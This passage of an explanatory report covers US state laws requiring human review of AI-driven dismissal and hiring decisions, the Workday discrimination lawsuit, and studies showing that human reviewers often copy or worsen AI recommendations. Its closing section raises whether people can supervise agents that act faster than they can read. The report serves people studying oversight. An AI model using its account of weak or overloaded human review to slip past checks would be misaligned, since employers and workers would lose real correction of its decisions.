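If the payroll manager approves the recommendation without reading it, the hospital breaks the law, whether that counts as relying solely on the agent or as relying primarily on it without the required corroboration.

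If the manager recounts the payslips, she will find that 7,000 is correct and might believe she has corroborated the output. The figure is still misleading, because Carla was on leave for five months. The personnel file would show this, but the manager may never open it, because the law lets her check either the original data or other evidence. This is the weakest part of the review requirement, since the original data will often lead to the same mistake.

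Once she opens the file, she can see that Carla processed 1,000 payslips for each month she worked, as many as Ana. The hospital may not use the recommendation.

If Carla had worked all 12 months and the file contained two warnings for paying staff late, the manager could corroborate the recommendation and the hospital could dismiss her. The hospital would have to notify her that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. The notice would also have to include a contact for questions and a statement that the hospital may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She could then ask for a description of her own data that the system used. In the Andon Market case, the clock-in records could have served as evidence much as the warnings do here.

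If the hospital ignores these requirements, the civil penalty is $500 per violation, about four days of Carla's pay. California's labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. Carla could not sue under it for her lost wages. National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions* notes that employees may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf, but argues that workers will remain vulnerable without a strong right to sue for themselves.

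### The broader bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, an earlier No Robo Bosses Act. According to National Law Review, the two bills differ mainly in whom they cover and when employers must tell people about the software.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Nearly all, including hiring, promotion and job assignments | Discipline and dismissal |
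| People | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before using the system | In most cases | None |
| Notice after a decision | Yes | Yes, if the employer relied primarily on the system |

Sources disagree on whether SB 7 would have given rejected applicants a human reviewer. The law firm Steptoe, in *Potential Employment Obligations Coming To California In The Near Future*, read the bill as requiring human oversight of hiring, pay and scheduling as well as discipline and dismissal. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* describes the ban on relying solely on software as limited to discipline and dismissal. If Law360 is right, applicants would have received a notice but no human review had the bill not been vetoed.

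The California Chamber of Commerce led the business opposition to SB 7. It argued that treating contractors like employees contradicted existing law and would make contractors more expensive for small businesses. It also warned that too much AI regulation could make the state less competitive. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) quotes Newsom's objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".

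The unions focus more on what happens to workers when nobody checks the software. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, supported SB 7, saying that employers were treating workers as collateral damage of new technology. After Newsom signed SB 947, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory and presented the law as a way to keep humans in control. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, pointed to errors and bias in AI systems, and his office said that workplace software had led employers to fire people by mistake.

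The Chamber's objection about contractors does not apply to SB 947, which does not cover them. Newsom had a point about notices, since a worker who receives one for every minor tool will probably stop reading them. The compromise is harder to defend in the case of applicants, because they are the least likely to find out that software rejected them.

### Layoffs that AI causes

A second Californian law, SB 951, concerns layoffs caused by automation. California already requires employers with at least 75 staff to give notice, normally 60 days, before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days. From 1 January 2027, if AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the layoff, the notice must identify the jobs and work locations affected, the functions the employer is automating and the type of technology. It must begin with the words "This notice is for a technology displacement." The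 state will publish summaries.

SB 951 does not require a person to approve the staffing plan or choose who is laid off. A company that replaces 60 call-centre workers with a chatbot must send the new notice even if its executives picked every name, but a company that lets an agent pick 60 names to meet an ordinary budget cut need not. The public summaries could still provide a useful count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI, though an employer may be able to blame falling sales instead. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents.

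In a pending lawsuit filed in July 2026, a group of Meta employees allege that software helped choose whom the company laid off in May, when it cut about 8,000 people. According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, they say Meta used activity-monitoring data and algorithm-assisted performance rankings that gave lower scores to people with certain disabilities or on approved leave. If they are right, Meta made the same mistake that the payroll agent made with Carla, on a much larger scale.

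### Human review after the decision in Colorado

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers hiring. The governor approved it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaced a broader law from 2024 that never took effect.

The act applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. An employer must tell people beforehand that it uses the software. If the decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to explain it and the software's role in it. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

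Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to do the review;
- avoid defaulting to the software's output;
- have enough information to understand the software's purpose, limits and main factors.

This is one of the fuller statutory definitions of meaningful human review, but it sets no minimum time per case and no limit on a reviewer's caseload. Even a trained reviewer with the right documents would have trouble considering the evidence in 90 seconds.

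The payroll clerk from the first example would be better off in Colorado than in California. Colorado's act exempts health-care providers from many of its duties, but not when they make employment decisions. The hospital would have to explain the software's role in her rejection, and she could challenge the count of one year's experience. A reviewer who opened her covering letter would find the missing two years. She would have a weaker case if the hospital gave her only a suitability score of 48, because people can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. The act does not require the hospital to keep the post open during the review.

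The act also exempts tools used solely to summarise or organise information for a human. The exemption probably covers many of the AI summaries that recruiters described to Surati and colleagues.

Only Colorado's Attorney General can enforce the act. Until 2030, employers that have not knowingly or repeatedly broken it normally get 60 days to correct a violation before any legal action. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the act, but they keep their rights under discrimination law.

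### If the manager agrees with the software, did it influence her?

The act left the details to the Attorney General, whose department published draft rules in August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October. The most disputed presumption in the October draft, described in National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, is that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the decision matches it. This applies even if a manager also interviews every candidate for promotion and reads their files, though the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

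The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool for independent reasons. The Chamber also fears that employers will see less value in human review if it does not exempt them from the law.

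The first part of this argument is right, but the presumption leads to notice, an explanation and a chance of review for the person affected. It does not make the decision illegal. Under the draft, the employer can rebut the presumption by showing independent review of substantial information. The employer knows what its manager read and the applicant cannot find out, so it seems fair to ask the employer for the evidence.

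The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes an example explanation in which an employer tells an unsuccessful applicant that a software score counted equally with the scores from employees who interviewed them. Under that draft, an employer could not merely cite its "internal standards". The draft also called for an independent reviewer where feasible, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The October draft would have required employers to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected someone's data, which could matter a great deal to a worker facing dismissal.

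Participants at a Colorado rulemaking hearing on 26 October debated whether the test of meaningful review should be the reviewer's independence and care or a change in the result, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

The department's rules, adopted on 19 November, list four factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable: the possible harm to the person, the cost, the technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* explains that an employer that refuses a review has to support its refusal with specific evidence. An employer should find it much harder to justify refusing one dismissed employee than refusing 450 rejected applicants who all ask in the same week.

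### Can Colorado enforce its law?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging Colorado's law in federal court. It sued on 9 April 2026, when the 2024 version was still on the books, and the US Justice Department intervened a few weeks later, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications.

A court order gives xAI 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the new act. Counting from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. The Attorney General cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on such a request. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI may not file one, and advises businesses to keep preparing. The act still takes effect on 1 January, but only the Attorney General can enforce it, so employers may face no penalties at first.

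The case is part of a wider federal effort to limit state AI laws. As of September 2026, the administration was pursuing this through proposed legislation, Justice Department lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money, according to Mondaq's *Legislation Limits AI Use In California Workplace Decisions*. None of these has so far overridden SB 947 or SB 26-189, and a threat to withhold money does not by itself cancel a state law. Some members of Congress have instead introduced a No Robot Bosses Act, which would restrict automated decisions nationally and, unlike California's law, let workers sue.

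### California's privacy rules and other hiring laws

California also has privacy regulations on automated decisions that cover hiring. They apply from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which excludes many small companies and most non-profits. They would therefore not usually apply to a non-profit hospital.

The regulations apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, meaning that the business acts on the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves 200 rejections without opening a file would fail the second condition.

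An employer with this kind of human involvement is exempt from the rules on automated decisions. An employer without it must tell people before using the software and generally let them opt out, with exceptions such as when the employer offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. SB 947, by contrast, requires a manager's review, and doing the review does not exempt the employer from the other requirements. A large Californian company that dismisses someone mainly on an agent's recommendation may have to check both sets of rules, and complying with SB 947 does not excuse it from the privacy regulations.

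New York City and Illinois laws focus on bias and disclosure. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring and promotion tools to have had them independently audited for bias within the previous year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in advance that the tool will be used. The law does not require a person to review rejections.

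Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups and required them to disclose its use in hiring, promotion and dismissal. An older Illinois law requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews.

### Can a software vendor be liable as an employer's agent?

The best-known American case about hiring software predates the new state laws. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software processed almost a million job applications a day in 2024. He says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

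Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. It told the court that it only supplied software that helped its customers screen applicants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Mobley argued that Workday was liable as the employers' "agent", which here means a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, not an AI agent.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) describes. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. A spreadsheet that only applied an employer's filter would not be doing that part of hiring. Because a judge at that stage assumes that the alleged facts are true, the ruling established that a vendor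 can be an agent if it does these things, but not that Workday had done them.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims rest on "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disproportionately harms one group, whether or not anyone intended it to. A defendant can still win by justifying the practice, typically by showing that it relates to the job. President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 against federal agencies' use of the theory, but private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

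In May 2025 Lin conditionally certified the age claims as a "collective", a group lawsuit that people have to join individually. People aged 40 and over could join if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and its tools had not recommended them. Workday can still ask the court to break up the group.

Workday lost two further rulings in the summer of 2026. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June Workday failed to get claims under California law dismissed. In July Lin refused to let the company immediately appeal a decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The law firm Duane Morris stresses that the June decision was not a final ruling on the merits.

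### What do the figures against Workday show?

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class covering other claims, including race, sex and disability. A class action could include millions of applicants without each having to join. According to a summary of the motion by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, the plaintiffs' experts found differences in rejections of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

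These numbers make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they do not show how large the differences are, so the court will also need the rejection rates. Suppose software rejects 80% of a million white applicants and 81% of a million Black applicants. That gap is about 18 standard deviations, because even a small gap is hard to produce by chance in such large groups. With 10,000 people in each group, 18 standard deviations would require a gap of about ten percentage points. The one-point gap would easily pass the usual US test for discriminatory impact, which compares the groups' success rates, because those rates are 19% and 20%.

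The plaintiffs also say that many rejections arrived very soon after people applied, often at night or at weekends, which they take as a sign that no person reviewed the applications. The timing is reasonable evidence that software sent the rejection emails, but weaker evidence that an AI model evaluated the applicants, because a simple screening question about the right to work can also trigger an automatic rejection at any hour.

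Workday says the claims are false, its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". It also says the tools consider only qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs describe a common screening system that put people at a disadvantage across many employers.

Each description could be true of some customers. Baltimore's city government uses Workday but had not adopted AI screening of CVs, according to a city statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review. Another employer might have full control over the settings and use it to reject every low-ranked applicant automatically. A customer's formal control therefore does not prove that a person looked at any application. Records of which tools each employer switched on, what they recommended and whether a recruiter then opened the file would be much better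 evidence than either side's general description.

This variety also helps Workday resist a group lawsuit. On 10 November 2026 it asked the court not to let the workers proceed as a group, arguing that they cannot show the tools were used against them in the same way (Hoff, 2026). Lin has scheduled a hearing for March 2027 on whether they can do so. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

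### Who pays if the software discriminates?

If the plaintiffs win, a vendor could be liable for what its software does across thousands of employers, and the employers would still face their own liability. Disparate-impact law concerns the hiring process's effect on a protected group, so an employer cannot defend itself merely by showing that a recruiter approved each rejection. Recruiters' review might matter more to the vendor, because plaintiffs would have more difficulty arguing that employers handed over the decision if recruiters regularly read the files and overruled the tool.

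Colorado's act requires courts hearing state discrimination claims to divide fault between the vendor and the employer according to what each did wrong. A vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended, advertised or agreed. If an employer buys a scheduling tool and uses it to choose whom to dismiss, the vendor can normally cite that misuse as a defense.

The act also voids contract terms that would make a vendor or an employer cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. An employer in Colorado therefore cannot rely on a vendor's promise to pay for the employer's mistakes, and a vendor cannot use its standard terms to make the employer pay for a biased model.

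## Does human review make hiring decisions better?

The laws in California and Colorado are based on the assumption that a person who reviews software's output will catch at least some of its mistakes. Research on hiring only partly supports this assumption. In one large study, recruiters made an AI's choices fairer, but in several experiments, reviewers copied an AI's bias or replaced its correct recommendations with wrong ones.

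A human reviewer can make hiring decisions more accurate but less fair, or the reverse, so the question needs a separate answer for each. A decision is accurate if it picks the people who will do the job best, and fair if it treats groups, such as women and men, the same way.

The answer also depends on whether recruiters using an AI tool are compared with recruiters working without it or with the tool working alone. The first comparison matters to an employer deciding whether to buy a screening tool, and the second to one deciding whether to remove the recruiter. Few hiring studies let the AI decide alone, so most provide more evidence about the value of the tool than about the value of the reviewer.

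### Gender balance at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers studied the largest number of real decisions, analysing 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the job portal Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. The portal's algorithm proposed 100 candidates for each vacancy, but recruiters could skip this list and search for themselves. They usually contacted 15 to 25 people.

They measured fairness by dividing the share of available women whom Jobindex contacted by the share of available men it contacted. Suppose the database holds CVs from 100 women and 150 men, and a recruiter contacts 8 of the women and 15 of the men. That is 8% of the women and 10% of the men, so the ratio is 0.8. If she had contacted 10 women, the ratio would be 1, even though she would still have contacted more men than women.

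If Jobindex had automatically contacted the algorithm's top candidates, the ratio would have averaged 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the algorithm's list and 0.85 when they opened it. Recruiters were therefore fairer than the algorithm alone, and fairer still when they opened its list.

This doesn't show that the algorithm made recruiters fairer. Nobody assigned vacancies at random, and recruiters often decided whether to open the list based on the job's sector and how difficult the job seemed. The ratio also counts everyone whose CV was online, whatever their profession. A search for an electrician lowers it even if the recruiter is fair, because men wrote about four in five of the CVs in that category. If recruiters skipped the list more often for such jobs, their own searches would look less fair than they were. The gap is also smaller than the 0.063 given in the paper's text,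 because the two averages, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041.

A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing, because the mix of jobs is the same on both sides and cannot explain any difference. In the 37,070 cases where recruiters opened the list, the algorithm's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85.

The improvement came in two steps. Among the algorithm's suggestions, recruiters picked people at a ratio of 0.79. They then searched the database for more candidates, and the people they found had a ratio of 0.88. A recruiter who could only approve or refuse an agent's suggestions could not have done this search.

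It is unclear how the recruiters balanced their lists by gender. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, so they may not have done it deliberately. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm learned to favor men from decisions recruiters made when they could still see names and photos.

The study measures which candidates recruiters contacted, but not how well they did the job if hired. Jobindex doesn't usually learn whom the employer hired. It does know whether candidates replied with interest, and the more balanced lists did no worse on this. That is mild evidence that making the lists fairer did not make them less accurate, though an interested candidate is not necessarily a good one. Kaya works for Jobindex, which supplied the data.

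### Copying a biased recommendation

A University of Washington experiment had a much less encouraging result. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for interview. The participants came from an online research panel, and many had little or no hiring experience.

Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, which the CVs signalled through names and memberships of student and cultural associations. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

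Participants first did the task without AI. For the other three vacancies, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen how biased these were. One set included a white and a non-white candidate. Another included only candidates of one race, and a third had a milder bias, which in some versions matched the bias the researchers had measured in real language models.

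Participants had to pick three people, so a list without the unqualified candidate always had a majority of one race. For well-paid jobs, 49% of the lists participants made without AI had a white majority. The share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. With the milder bias towards white candidates, the AI favoured them 74% of the time and participants did so 75%.

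The 90% figure does not mean that nine out of ten people chosen were white, because participants who accepted both of the AI's white candidates still had to choose a third person. Even these participants normally chose two white people and one non-white person. In a real hiring process, a recruiter choosing eight people to interview from 600 applicants would not have to include anyone the AI had left out.

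Scepticism about the AI did not reliably stop participants from following its recommendations. Among those who called the recommendations poor, choices still shifted by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Before choosing, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, similar to the tests used in workplace bias training. Their choices followed racial stereotypes about 13% less, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

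The experiment made agreement with the AI unusually easy. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants had no reason to reject a biased recommendation on merit. Participants also had little at stake. In 15% of the trials, which Wilson and colleagues excluded, they picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Recruiters who have to work with the person they choose may read more carefully, but the ICO's manager who only glanced at red-rated applicants suggests that many do not.

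### Reviewers who knew that the AI discriminated

People can hardly correct a bias they do not know about, so warning them seems natural. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

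The applicants in this experiment were also real people. The researchers had asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and to play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The HR professionals then chose whom to "hire" for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to "lend" to in the money game. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more for choosing well.

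One group chose without AI. A second group received recommendations from a model that used gender and nationality, and that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A third group used a model that ignored both traits. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of model they had, and warned the second group that relying on theirs might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how many plus or minus signs each applicant received for being male or female.

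The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. Participants favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory model also made them less likely to choose Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarised the results, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

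However, these participants often overruled the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overruled both models partly to choose the kind of person they had earlier said they preferred, and Germans tended to prefer Germans while Italians tended to prefer Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, or rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

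Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI model, but they actually earned no more with AI than without it. Their review therefore lowered accuracy without making the results reliably fairer.

The experiment also shows how accuracy and fairness can conflict. In the hiring task, the discriminatory model predicted applicants' results correctly 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, though the researchers caution that both figures may be too high. A reviewer who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to prefer the discriminatory model. In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Only 13 people took part in these interviews, but an employer who pays recruiters by results should not expect them to choose differently.

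### Do better tools make reviewers careless?

An older experiment led many people to think that reviewers can do worse when the AI is better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each and pick people with strong mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills that had tested everyone's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could check whether each choice was right.

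He expected better AI to reduce recruiters' effort, and used a simple model to show why this could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and checking an application properly always gives the right answer but takes effort that reduces her benefit by 0.2. If the AI is 75% certain, checking raises her chance of being right by 0.25, which outweighs the effort, so she checks and decides correctly. If the AI is 85% certain, checking would add only 0.15, so she accepts the recommendation and is wrong 15% of the time.

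The experiment partly supported this. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time spent less time on each application, followed the AI's advice more automatically, and were less accurate than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

The economist Jason Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would hold up. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the stronger one. The gap between the two tools is only one percentage point, and the stronger tool was also described more warmly, which might have influenced recruiters more than its accuracy did. Collins is more confident about the findings on time and effort.

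His figures are also evidence against the idea that the recruiters weren't paying attention. A recruiter who approved everything without reading it would have scored 85% with the stronger tool. The recruiters scored about 74%, so they must have overruled the tool often, and usually wrongly.

A reviewer of yes-or-no recommendations improves accuracy only if more than half of the recommendations she overrules are wrong. Suppose a tool is right about 85 of 100 applicants and she overrules 15 recommendations at random. On average, she corrects about two mistakes and makes about 13 new ones. Accuracy falls to roughly 74%, as it did in the experiment. Only 15% of the recommendations she overrules at random would be wrong, so she has to do more than three times better than chance to improve accuracy. If the tool were right 95% of the time, she would have to do more than ten times better.

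*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), found a similar pattern well beyond hiring. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. *Human oversight of AI*, an overview in the psychology magazine In-Mind, also reports that people tend to reduce an AI's accuracy and sometimes add errors to outputs that were accurate or fair.

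The results from Italy and Germany fit this pattern, as does the earlier research that linked managers' exceptions to shorter tenure. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) mentions another field study, by Cowgill (2020), in which a machine-learning model that screened CVs selected better candidates than human reviewers did. The model also selected more people with unusual backgrounds for interviews.

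### When AI gives recruiters something new to read

In most of these experiments, the AI and the reviewer judged the same few facts. Newer tools can also collect information, mainly by interviewing applicants, and recruiters seem to use that information well.

Aka and colleagues ran two randomised experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI. Some recruiters saw only the CVs and a score for how well each CV matched the job. Others also saw a report in which the AI rated each applicant's skills. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the recruiters' shortlists without knowing which recruiter had picked them.

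Of the candidates recruiters chose with the report, 46% passed that final interview, compared with 29% of those they chose without it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from one to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, which began with 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job, found a difference of 20 points, but the true difference could plausibly be zero.

The reports probably helped because they exposed applicants' exaggeration. About one in five applicants who finished the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill that the AI rated as "Not Familiar". An independent expert who watched 60 of the recordings agreed with the AI on 96% of such ratings. Each report also linked to the video and transcript, but recruiters usually didn't open them. They benefited from the AI's findings without checking how it had reached its ratings, so the result is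 weak evidence of whether they would have caught a mistake.

Three quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Aka and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Avery and colleagues in which requiring applicants to record an interview for an AI cut the number who continued by about 53%, with the largest losses among the best-qualified applicants and among women. A recruiter cannot correct this by reviewing the applicants who remain.

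*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest trial of AI interviews, held in the Philippines with about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs. A recruitment company, PSG Global Solutions, randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

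Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The company's recruiters had predicted the opposite. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of the paper adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, so lower standards do not seem to explain the additional offers.

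The AI covered more of the required topics, and recruiters gave higher interview scores to the people it had interviewed. But when making offers, they relied less on those scores and more on the language test, which looks like sensible caution about an interview they had not conducted. They also took about twice as long to review an AI's interview as one of their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

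The trial's only evidence on fairness is a survey of applicants, in which 3.3% of those in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% in the human group. Jabarian and Henkel did not show that the job offers themselves became fairer. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended.

This trial is good evidence for the division of labour it tested, in which an AI asks the questions and a person judges the answers. It doesn't show that AI can hire better than recruiters, as people sometimes claim, or that having a human in the loop works, because a person made the decision in every group and nobody knows what would have happened if the AI had made the offers. Amazon's Connect Talent differs because its AI also scores the interview, so recruiters start from the AI's judgement.

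### Why do the results differ?

Only some of these studies show how the AI would have done without a reviewer.

| Study and measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and Bogers: women's contact rate divided by men's | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Wilson and colleagues: lists with a white majority, when the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs | 49% | 100% | 90% |
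| Dell'Acqua: correct decisions, weaker tool | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Dell'Acqua: correct decisions, stronger tool | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Aka and colleagues: finalists who passed a blind interview | 29% | Not tested | 46% |

Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern explains most of the rows. Jobindex's recruiters were fairer than the algorithm and improved its lists, while Dell'Acqua's recruiters were less accurate than the stronger tool and made its results worse. The Washington experiment is the exception. Its participants chose evenly when working alone, so they should have been able to correct a biased AI, but they barely did.

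**Some errors are easier for a reviewer to see than others**, which probably explains much of this. The hospital's recruiter can find the payroll clerk's missing two years by reading one covering letter. A racial preference rarely shows up in a single case. An unbiased tool that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both white candidates one time in six, so a participant who saw this happen once had little reason to be suspicious. The pattern would be obvious after 200 vacancies, but each participant saw only three sets of recommendations. Approving decisions one at a time therefore makes unfairness hard to notice, even for a reviewer who is good at noticing mistakes.

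The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that reviewers who recognize bias also need to know how to respond to it. Its participants knew about the bias but not what to do about it, and in interviews they asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points to a difficulty in giving that guidance. A reviewer can check whether the software miscounted a candidate's years of experience, but people disagree about what a fair shortlist looks like, and it is unclear whether an employer's reviewer has to adopt the software provider's definition. Without an agreed standard, reviewers can disagree about whether an override corrects discrimination or introduces it.

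**What the reviewer knows** matters most for accuracy. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models no information that the professionals lacked, and the professionals had almost no extra information of their own. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment judged strangers' mathematical ability from a form. Neither group could telephone a referee or ask an applicant what a "finance assistant" did. The reviewers added little in these experiments, but they also had little chance to use knowledge the model lacked, which is the best reason for having a reviewer. The results are good evidence against asking a recruiter to second-guess a prediction from the same data, but weak evidence about a payroll manager who knows that only one employee can run the pension system.

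At Jobindex and in the micro1 experiments, the recruiter and the software each contributed something the other lacked. Jobindex recruiters could search the whole database beyond the algorithm's 100 suggestions, while in the micro1 experiments the AI provided the new information.

**Limited time** is a likely cause, though none of these studies deliberately varied it. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate because they thought real recruiters take about that long. At Jobindex, women's ratio was about 0.69 among the CVs that recruiters opened in their own searches and 0.81 among the people they contacted, which suggests that closer attention helped. The ratio also varied from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be because managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. A four-minute task cannot measure the further effects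 of long queues on attention, or any loss of skill among reviewers over the years.

Of the possible causes, **whether the reviewer judges first** has the least evidence behind it. It is plausible that someone who has already formed an opinion is harder to sway. But recruiters at Jobindex saw the algorithm's list before they searched and still produced the fairest lists in the study. Participants in Washington began with a vacancy that had no AI recommendations, then followed the AI on the next three. The first vacancy had different candidates, however, so this does not test the idea properly. A proper test would show reviewers the same applicants and vary only when the recommendation appears.

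### What a better trial would measure

A trial of human review should randomly assign similar applicants to a recruiter, the AI, or the AI with a recruiter who can overrule it, and report accuracy and fairness separately for each group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, also recommends measuring the quality of reviewers' corrections and overrides. Counting overrides would not be enough, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters often overruled the stronger tool, and an auditor who looked only at the count might have taken this as a sign of good independent judgment.

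Accuracy is hard to measure because employers see how people perform only if they hire them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns against treating the unknown results of everyone else as failures. To learn more, an employer would have to interview or hire a small random sample of the applicants rejected by both the tool and the recruiter. Fairness is easier to measure in this respect because an employer that knows which group each applicant belongs to can compare rejection rates between groups without hiring anyone.

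None of these studies tested the review of dismissals, although that is where SB 947 requires it. Experiments on strangers' CVs are a poor guide to dismissals, because a manager who reviews a dismissal knows the worker and can ask her what happened, which should help with accuracy. But the manager may also dislike the worker, or have asked for the recommendation, as the manager at Andon Labs in effect did. Mistakes would be even harder to count than in hiring, because an employer cannot observe how a dismissed worker would have performed if she had stayed.

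## Can people supervise agents that act faster than they can read?

The reviewers in the hiring experiments had a few recommendations to judge, but an agent that has worked through the night leaves much more to read. If the hospital's agent recorded 1,000 words for each of its 212 rejections, covering the searches it ran, the documents it opened and its reasons, the recruiter would need almost 15 hours to read them at 240 words a minute. The agent would have moved on to the next vacancy long before she finished.

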